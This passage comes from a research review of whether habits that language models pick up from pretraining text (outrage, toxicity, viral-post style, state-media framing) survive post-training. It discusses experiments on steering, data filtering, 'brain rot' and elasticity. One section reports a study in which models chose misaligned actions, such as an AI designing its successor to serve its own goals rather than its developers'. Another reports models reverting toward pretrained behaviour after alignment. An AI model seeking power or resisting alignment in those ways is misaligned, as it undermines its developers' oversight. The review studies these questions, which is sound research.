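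The journalists' paragraphs were labelled angry more often (8.0%) than the models' (6.1% to 7.7%). The models also wrote fewer fearful paragraphs (8.3% to 9.3%, against 10.8%) and slightly more joyful ones. The gap in anger is about 258 paragraphs for Falcon, which is too many to be chance, but about 43 for one Llama model, which could be chance.

Post-training can't explain this milder tone, because none of the models had gone through it. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the removal of toxic text from Llama's corpus may be partly responsible. Their sampling settings may also have contributed, because they favoured likely words and most news paragraphs are neutral. The test may also understate the difference, because a journalist's headline had already set the tone.

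The gap looks wider for tuned models writing social media posts. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), a measure of offensive language averages 0.021 for human posts and 0.0085 for posts by GPT-4o-mini. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) reports that models prompted to write replies on X lean towards positive emotions. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how models portray disability, finds more words of anger, disgust, fear and sadness in Reddit users' posts than in posts by Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. The models' posts leaned towards words such as "grateful" and "proud". Disability may invite an uplifting tone, so the gap might not be the same size in posts about a council.

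Models sometimes make text more emotional. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* finds that when models edited people's argumentative essays, positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. Human revisions typically changed any emotion by less than 5%. The 2025 survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* finds that machine-written text is consistently more neutral than human text, but that studies disagree about whether it is more or less negative. One study in the survey found that machine-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones.

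A chatbot's answers can also contain a lot of negative emotion but almost no anger. *AI in Mental Health* (2025) scores eight assistants' answers to questions about depression, anxiety and stress. Fear averages 0.616 and anger 0.01. There is no human baseline, but an overall score for negative emotion would have hidden the difference between the two.

*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) reports that GPT-4 answered negatively worded prompts in a negative tone only about 14% of the time. The figure was between 10% and 16% for neutral and positive prompts, so the user's tone made little difference to how often it answered negatively.

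Subject matter may have more influence. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compares how recent models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Nemotron, respond to true and false headlines. False headlines drew more fear and anger, although the models differed greatly in how emotional their responses were. Since false headlines tend to be more sensational, some of the anger in an assistant's answer may come from the material a user gives it. The experiment measures emotion in responses, so it can't show whether the models blamed anyone.

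### Base and tuned models with the same opening

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) comes close to comparing base and tuned models on the same text. Nine open models, including base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, wrote one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and a Reddit politics forum. A classifier was better at telling human replies from the tuned models' replies than from the base models'.

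Toxicity was among the most useful features for identifying nearly every model. On Reddit, the models also differed from people in their use of words related to aggression and power. However, a feature can be useful to a classifier whether the models have too much of it or too little, and Pagan and colleagues do not report an anger rate for each model.

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) made a more controlled comparison, though of frustration and distress. They started with 20 frustrated answers by the tuned version of Gemma 27B, half to impossible number puzzles and half to text questions. They cut off every answer where emotional language began, and also cut the puzzle answers after 20 tokens, while the tone was still neutral. Another model paraphrased these openings to remove traces of Gemma's style. Base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo then continued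 each opening 50 times, and a judge model scored the continuations for frustration from 0 to 10.

The base models behaved fairly similarly. On the text questions, 5% of Qwen's continuations, 8% of Gemma's and 14% of OLMo's scored 5 or more for frustration. Post-training lowered frustration in Qwen and OLMo but raised it in Gemma. From the neutral openings, 6% of the tuned Gemma's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the tuned Qwen and OLMo. These percentages come from only ten puzzle openings, all originally written by Gemma, so the exact figures are uncertain.

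Further preference tuning on 280 pairs of answers cut Gemma's high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3% across a broader set of tests. Under the reweighting formula, that drop corresponds to a preference of about 5.2 units against such responses.

It is less clear that post-training would affect outrage in the same way. Gemma's responses mostly expressed self-blame, including one apology for its "absolutely abysmal performance", whereas outrage framing directs blame at someone else. The experiment shows that post-training can suppress or amplify negative emotion, but testing its effect on outrage would require opening prompts about an offence by a person or group.

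### Angry posts on request

Researchers sometimes have a legitimate reason to ask a tuned model for hostile posts, such as testing moderation rules on a simulated social network. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), the simulated posts become much more toxic when the instructions permit toxic language.

Examples can have a similar effect. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found few toxic replies when models played social media users without seeing any of their posts. When the prompt included a user's earlier tweets, most replies from nearly all the models were more toxic than that user's median tweet.

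A little further training can also bring the default rate back up. In *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on human posts raised its average for offensive language from 0.0085 to 0.022, almost exactly the human level.

Asking a model for emotion doesn't necessarily produce anger. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models rarely answered angry messages angrily by default. A one-line system prompt changed their emotional style considerably, but when instructed to be emotional, the models tended to overuse a sympathetic or sorrowful tone.

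These experiments measure toxicity and emotion, so they provide only indirect evidence about outrage framing. Outrage framing is probably easier to obtain from a model than toxic text, since it requires no insults and is common in ordinary campaign writing. For example, El and Zou's small tuned models wrote populist campaign statements even before they were trained on an audience's choices.

### Removing hostile text before pretraining

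If post-training leaves a model able to produce hostile text, a developer might prefer to keep such text out of the pretraining corpus. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) gave early evidence that this ability can persist. Further training on non-toxic text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but some prompts could still elicit it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that later training suppresses or redirects harmful behaviour without removing it.

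The filters developers use to remove harmful content may have little effect on outrage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for other individual harms to future work. An angry post about a playground would probably pass these filters if it contained neither.

A developer can also rewrite hostile passages. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a model rewrite hate speech while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, then fine-tuned existing models on the result. For GPT-2 XL, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.42 to 0.18. Shao and colleagues present this as a way to clean pretraining data but did not pretrain a model on the rewritten text, so the experiment can't show how a model would behave if it had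 never seen the original.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tests the effects of filtering pretraining data on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Stronger toxicity filters made models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. A filter that kept 61% of the C4 corpus lowered average question-answering scores by 2.7%, though the loss of so much training text may explain part of this. Filtering for quality instead of toxicity increased toxic output.

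The same work removed one kind of source at a time from another corpus, the Pile. Removing books, which made up 6.9% of the data, lowered a combined measure of toxic output by about 6%. Removing the sources classed as social, which made up only 1.2%, raised it by 0.4%. This shows that a model can learn toxic language from respectable sources such as books. It doesn't show that social media text is harmless, because the social sources were such a small share of the data.

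Maini and colleagues, who advocate acting before post-training, found that removing unsafe text from pretraining data can backfire when done alone. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on differently treated web text, then tested how often the models complied with harmful requests after safety training and further fine-tuning on mathematics. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on the unfiltered text and 43.8% for one pretrained on only the safest documents. Adding rewritten versions of the less severe unsafe documents lowered it to 33.6%, and adding examples of refusals and moral explanations brought it down to 20.0%. These rates measure compliance and don't show whether the models' replies were angry or polite.

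### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to removal. The team pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of text from C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus text from the message board 4chan. They varied the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps and trained two models at each level.

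They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. Here it was applied to 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, one of statements about social groups and the other of unfinished sentences chosen because they tend to draw toxic continuations.

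| Treatment | Groups: no 4chan | Groups: 10% 4chan | Sentences: no 4chan | Sentences: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

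Training on 4chan text made the model more toxic before treatment, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the model trained without that text. For preference tuning, the reweighting formula alone predicts the opposite, because the model that starts out more hostile should also end up more hostile under the same reward.

Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary web text. The 4chan model's prediction error rose from 2.62 to 3.23, and the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. Weak steering allows a fairer comparison because it barely affected either model's error. About 10% 4chan text worked best for steering, and larger amounts reduced the benefit. The models were small, and the best proportion could be very different for a large one.

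The proposed explanation is that the model learned a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. Models have more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = maximum over all j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

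Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of two concepts, each with length 1. A result of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means the two concepts lie along the same line. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Moving the model one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units away from informality, so its answers become stiff. With an overlap of 0.2, this side effect would be much smaller.

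In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. In the OLMo models, they trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from each attention head's activity, which does not measure entanglement directly. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text, and more heads were especially accurate. This supports the idea that the model represents toxicity more clearly, but it is only indirect evidence that this representation overlaps less with others.

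### Whether the result should extend to outrage framing

Filtering has worked better for removing knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Those models later learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model did. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports similar success with text related to biological threats. It suggests that toxicity may be different because a model needs precise facts to explain a dangerous procedure but not to be rude, so exposure to unwanted text during training may help only with behavior that doesn't require such facts.

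Outrage framing seems to be like rudeness in that a model can produce it without specialist knowledge, for example by accusing a council of betrayal, and this is a reason to expect the 4chan result to extend to it. But the benefit came from adding a trait that was nearly absent from the clean corpus, and outrage framing is probably not scarce in ordinary corpora, since filters leave in plenty of opinion pieces and comment threads. If so, the result is a reason for developers not to try to remove every outraged post, but it gives them little reason to add more.

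Outrage framing may be harder to separate from things a model should be able to write. An accurate report that a mayor took bribes describes a moral offence by a named person, as an outraged post might. If a model represents the two in similar ways, steering it away from outrage could make it vague about real wrongdoing. More examples of outrage might not solve this, because some of the overlap comes from the subject matter.

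Researchers could test whether outrage framing survives in language models by training some models on a clean corpus with different amounts of outraged but civil posts added, and others on the same corpus with calm posts on the same subjects. After giving all the models the same preference tuning, they could ask readers to rate how angry each model's writing was and identify whom it blamed. They would also need to check that the models could still report a bribery conviction plainly.

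## Experiments that train models on platform text and then try to undo it

The experiment proposed for outrage framing would add posts to the training data and then examine how the models write. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four tuned models further on short, popular, real posts from X, but they examined the models' abilities instead of their writing. They measured the damage and tried to repair it. "Brain rot" is slang for what large amounts of trivial online content supposedly do to people's minds.

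### Two definitions of junk

The researchers started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Only about 3% of all posts drew more than 500 reactions, and only about 1% exceeded 100 tokens. The comparison posts came to 1.22 million tokens, so the researchers cut the junk to the same size.

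The second definition used style and content. GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk or high quality, using a prompt that listed the signs of junk as clickbait language, exaggerated claims, conspiracy theories, spam, and showing off about holidays or relationships. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time. This definition comes close to clickbait cadence but also covers falsehood, so even a calmly worded conspiracy theory counts as junk.

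The four models were Llama 3 8B Instruct, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers put each one through continual pretraining, which uses the same next-token task as ordinary pretraining but starts from an existing model. They then instruction-tuned every model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general requests and answers.

The table shows three of the results for Llama. The reasoning score comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with the model asked to think step by step before answering. The long-context score comes from RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. For harmful requests, a higher score means riskier answers.

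| Text added to Llama 3 8B | Reasoning | Long context | Risk on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Short popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary web text from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Posts labelled high quality | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| Posts labelled junk | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |

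Short popular posts did the most damage on all three tests. The reasoning score also fell steadily as their share of the training text rose, a pattern unlikely to be due to chance. It was 72.1 with none, 71.2 at 20%, 69.3 at 50%, 64.1 at 80% and 57.2 at 100%.

However, a good part of the harm also occurred without junk. Training on the same amount of ordinary web text lowered reasoning by 10.6 points, just over half of the 20-point drop from short popular posts. On long context, web text lowered scores by 3.6 points and short popular posts by 22.9, so the evidence for a specific effect of these posts is much stronger there. Under the second definition, the risk score was almost the same for junk and high-quality posts, so sensational style can't explain why it rose.

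The sensational posts also had little effect on reasoning unless the model trained on nothing else. When one post in five was high-quality, the reasoning score was 77.6, about the same as with no sensational posts. Any real corpus would contain a much larger share of other text.

Llama's reasoning score was 14.9 points lower after training on short popular posts than after training on long ones, the largest gap among the four models. The gaps for the Qwen models were 6.7, 4.5 and 3.9 points. Xing and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the short popular posts, and it lost about 5 points on the science questions when answering without written reasoning. But they compared it only with the original model, so some of that loss may have come from further training of any kind.

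### Separating popularity from length

The training text did not include like counts, so popularity could affect the models only through the wording of popular posts. To separate the effect of popularity from that of length, Xing and colleagues trained Llama on posts that met only one of the two criteria and compared each result with that of training on posts at the opposite extreme.

| Criterion for junk | Change in reasoning | Change in long context | Change in risk |
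|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popular | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Short and popular | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

The posts' popularity did more harm to reasoning, and their shortness did more harm on the other two measures. It makes sense that training on very short texts would hurt a model's handling of long ones. The damage to reasoning from popular posts is harder to explain.

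To look for an explanation, the researchers compared samples of 5,000 posts from each set. A classifier's average anger score was about five times as high in short popular posts as in long posts with no reactions, though even in the short posts it was only 0.016. The average score for negative sentiment was three times as high. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranking favoured angry tweets. But the two sets differed in length as well as popularity, so the comparison can't show which features are related to popularity rather than length. Repetition is an unlikely explanation, because the short popular posts contained fewer near-duplicates than the long ones.

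The posts that GPT-4o-mini labelled as junk contained more than twice as many attention markers, such as hashtags, words in capitals, repeated punctuation and clickbait words, as the high-quality ones. At least some of the training text therefore had the style of clickbait. The researchers did not count these markers in the text the models wrote after training.

The models' writing did change in that their answers left out reasoning. After training on short popular posts, Llama got 501 science questions wrong and gave no reasoning in 74.8% of those answers. A model trained on posts selected only for shortness got 402 wrong and gave no reasoning in 29.8% of them. The models had apparently learned to reply more briefly, like someone posting on X. This is the nearest the experiment comes to showing that a platform's style can carry over into an assistant's answers, but brevity is not one of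 the four platform habits.

### Trying to repair the damage

The simplest attempt at repair involved no training. GPT-4o-mini identified what was missing from the damaged Llama's answers, and Llama revised them. After six rounds, Llama skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. When Llama criticised its own answers instead, it skipped reasoning less often but made more mistakes overall than it did without criticism. So the damaged model could still write out its reasoning when prompted, although GPT-4o-mini's comments on facts and logic may also have helped it reach the right answers.

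Next, the researchers increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The table shows how far the damaged model remained from the original.

| Test | Gap with 5,000 examples | Gap after the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Long context | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 27.4 | 17.4 |

Performance on long-context tasks recovered most, while reasoning hardly recovered. Instruction tuning helped more than further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text or on the long posts with no reactions.

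Xing and colleagues conclude that the model had deeply internalised the damage. That may be right, but their repair was small compared with the post-training of recent models. The open model OLMo 3 was instruction-tuned on 2.15 million examples, 43 times the 50,000 used in the repair. The gaps also measure the distance from a model that never trained on posts, and the long posts had left gaps of 5.1, 4.2 and 6.6 points too. A fairer test would apply the same repair to the model trained on ordinary web text and check whether it recovered fully.

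The damage also depended on the learning rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, the long-context score was 87.6 after training on short popular posts and 91.9 after training on long ones. At ten times the usual rate, the scores were 11.6 and 40.3, so even the long posts did severe damage. A developer who updated a model on fresh posts at a low learning rate might see only a small effect.

### From damaged abilities to rhetorical habits

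Xing and colleagues also measured personality traits, using multiple-choice questions about how to act in various situations. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on short popular posts, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on long posts with no reactions. The larger Qwen2.5 model's score rose only from 0.5 to 1.1. Llama's large increase may therefore have more to do with that model than with viral posts. Choosing a callous answer in a quiz also doesn't mean a model will write angrily about a council.

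The experiment is therefore weak evidence about inheritance. It also differs from ordinary pretraining because the posts came after the model's main post-training and made up all of the new text. In a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 1.22 million tokens of posts would be about one part in eight million, and the full post-training would come afterwards.

This probably makes the experiment overstate what the same posts would do in an ordinary corpus. But a developer with its own platform could use far more posts, and might also update an existing model with new ones. Xing and colleagues say they are studying this kind of updating and do not aim to simulate pretraining from scratch.

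Researchers could still use the trained models to answer the question about style. They could give the models trained on junk posts and those trained on high-quality posts the same everyday requests, then count attention markers and closing hooks in the answers. The comparison would take very few resources because the training is already done.

### Neutral text in the style of Trump's tweets

A smaller test reversed the design by changing the style of the training text and measuring the model's opinions. The researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini also rated the rewritten excerpts for political bias. It labelled almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-leaning than right-leaning.

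The researcher then fine-tuned three copies of GPT-4.1, one on the rewritten excerpts, one on the originals and one on an equal mixture. They ran each model ten times through the Political Compass test, which covers economic and social views. The model trained on the rewritten excerpts gave significantly more authoritarian answers. The mixture had a smaller effect in the same direction.

The mixture account of language models offers an explanation. Training on a passage about natural selection that sounds like Trump may increase the weight the model gives to sources that write this way, and those sources also express opinions. A developer who trained a model on posts for their lively style could therefore change its political answers, even if none of the posts were political.

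This result may not apply to platform habits. Trump's style belongs to one famous person whose views are all over the web, whereas thousands of sites with very different politics use the same clickbait formulas. Another OpenAI model also wrote the training text, and a model can sometimes pick up traits from a closely related model's text even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. Repeating the test with rewrites by an unrelated model would help to rule this out. The test also didn't check whether GPT-4.1 began to answer ordinary questions in the style of a tweet.

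### Adding text about AI before post-training

To find out what survives post-training, researchers need to change the text that models train on beforehand. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, plus 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality or longer text. One version used this data unchanged, and for another they used a keyword list to remove most discussion of AI. Two more versions added synthetic documents to the unchanged data, making up about 1% of the total. In one version these documents showed AI systems behaving well, and in the other they showed them behaving badly.

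The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers or users would want. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

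| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations for instruction tuning and 270,000 pairs of answers for preference tuning. A difference from pretraining remained afterwards. Given a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on normal data.

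The bad examples had no such lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on normal data. This resembles the 4chan result, in which toxic pretraining text made later treatments work better. But when Tice and colleagues added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted.

Timing mattered for the good examples too. In one comparison, adding them throughout pretraining led to a misalignment rate of 13.2% after post-training, while adding about a tenth as many in a short final stage led to 15.2%. A modest amount of platform text could therefore have more influence if a developer used it late, as Xing and colleagues did, than if they spread it through the whole corpus.

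These results show that a 1% change in pretraining text can alter a tuned model, and listicles make up about 3% of web text after filtering. But the comparison is imperfect because the synthetic documents described how an AI behaves, which bears directly on what a model should do when told it is an AI assistant. A listicle about dentists contains no information about how assistants write. A model could learn the format and still associate it with websites rather than its own answers.

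The safety examples used in post-training also mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, whereas the questions were about deception and seeking power. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have removed more of the difference. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and can't say how much the results vary by chance.

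### Adding state media to an existing model

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining copies of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained little Chinese, each on one of three collections of text. The first held news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. To control for subject matter, the second held other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and from the same dates. The third was a random sample of Chinese web pages. They then gave each model standard post-training in English.

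The researchers asked the models in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, then compared the answers with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training. The model trained on just 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the model without extra articles answered yes, while a model trained on scripted news answered no and referred to a "people's democracy".

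All three collections made the answers more favourable, so some of the shift came from Chinese web text in general. The scripted articles had a stronger effect than unscripted news on the same events, which suggests that how the articles presented events mattered as well as which events they covered.

Post-training in English may have left more of the effect in place than post-training in Chinese would have. The project's website, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, reports that the effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. If shared characters help a tendency spread, English-language tuning might not reach everything a model has learned in Chinese, a limit that would not apply to platform habits learned in English.

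The same research found that 3.1 million documents in a public corpus of Chinese web text shared long passages with state-coordinated media, but only 12% of those documents came from a known government or news site. Clickbait could similarly spread beyond the sites where it began, which would make it hard to remove by blocking those sites.

A broader study of political content is less informative about causes. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the stances of training documents on eight policy issues with those of three families of open models and found a correlation of 0.88. The correlation was already visible in most of the base models and continued through post-training.

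However, the pretraining corpora all had similar political stances, so the study couldn't test whether a different corpus would have produced different models. The post-training data leaned left even more strongly. In OLMo 3's instruction-tuning data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one, compared with less than two to one in its pretraining data. A political stance could therefore persist because of pretraining, post-training or both.

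### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning with a method that needs less compute. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds per combination, which gave 12 tuned models. They then tested these models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

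If the biases came mainly from instruction data, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases. If they came mainly from pretraining, the models should resemble others built on the same base. To compare the two groupings, the researchers calculated a silhouette score. For each model, this is:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the other models in its group, and b is its average distance from the other group. If a is 0.9 and b is 1.0, the score is 0.1. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

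Grouping by base model gave an average score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining therefore explained the pattern better than instruction data did, but 0.104 is still low. Models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base, and the equivalent difference for instruction data was about 4%.

Itzhak and colleagues found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned on shared data. This is useful support because, in the main experiment, they trained only a small set of added parameters and used a reduced version of Flan.

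This experiment found a bias that appeared only after tuning but whose direction depended on the base model, which complicates the search for inherited habits. The researchers measured how much a conclusion's believability affects a model's judgement of a valid argument, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both base models scored close to zero. After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models above it.

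A test of the base model alone would have missed this. Similarly, a base model that rarely ends an answer with a hook could still have learned a tendency to do so that appears only after tuning. So a low rate in a base model is weaker evidence against inheritance than it seems.

OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and training method, any of which could affect their biases. The experiment therefore shows that something about the base model matters, but doesn't identify the pretraining text as the cause. The main experiment didn't include tuning on preference data, the stage at which raters reward lists.

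Style may also behave differently from reasoning biases. In Zhang and Wu's experiments, a few thousand documents were enough to shift a model's style. If researchers repeated the same swap and counted opening hooks and lists, the models might therefore group by instruction data. This test of inheritance would be inexpensive because developers have already released many open models tuned on the same data.

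### Whether models return to what they learned first

Post-training could also suppress a habit without removing it, and further training could then bring it back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity", by analogy with a spring.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in less space. Suppose that a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset, D₁, and a small post-training dataset, D₂, and that a little training on something else then disturbs it. In simplified form, the theory predicts:

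size of D₁ × loss of fit to D₁ ≈ size of D₂ × loss of fit to D₂

If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and post-training used 4 billion, the pretraining dataset is 2,500 times as large. The model's fit to the post-training data should then worsen about 2,500 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. On this view, a few billion tokens of polite answers only weakly protect against habits learned from trillions of tokens of web text.

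However, the theory makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that the model learns from all the datasets together, so their order makes no difference. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, timing evidently mattered as well as quantity, because a small amount of text near the end of pretraining had almost as much effect as ten times as much spread throughout.

Ji and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they saved copies of three Llama models at different points during instruction tuning. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers from later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721, for example). The researchers interpret this as resistance to tuning, but the earlier copies' answers might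 have been easier to predict.

The second experiment is closer to a test of style. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. After each stage, they gave the models the first few words of a review and used a classifier to measure how often the continuation was positive. Models trained on more positive reviews initially wrote positive continuations more often, but their rate dropped faster during training on negative reviews. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models approaching their pretrained behaviour.

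The initial drop was faster in larger models across a Qwen series with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also faster with more pretraining across copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If these trends continue, post-training could be easier to undo in commercial models than in these small ones, although commercial models also receive far more extensive post-training.

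Training on negative reviews is an awkward way to test whether a model returns to its pretraining, because it pushes the model away from positive reviews whatever the model learned first. Harmless, unrelated text would be a better test. Tice and colleagues did something like this by training their tuned models further on multiple-choice and coding questions. In an early version of their experiment, the model with normal pretraining data returned to roughly the misalignment rate of its base model. The models pretrained on filtered data, with or without good examples, became slightly better behaved. The direction of the change therefore depended on the pretraining, as elasticity predicts.

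Elasticity also suggests another reading of the Brain Rot experiment. The four models had already been post-trained, so training on posts may have weakened the effects of that earlier training instead of teaching the models bad habits. This would explain why ordinary web text also made answers to harmful requests riskier, and why instruction tuning repaired more of the damage than clean text did. It doesn't explain the long-context results, where short popular posts did a lot of harm and ordinary web text did little.

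The same kind of test would work for a platform habit. Researchers could choose a tuned model that rarely uses closing hooks but whose base model often adds them to advice, then fine-tune it on coding problems and ask it for advice again. If the hooks returned, the model could not have learned them from the coding problems, which would contain none.
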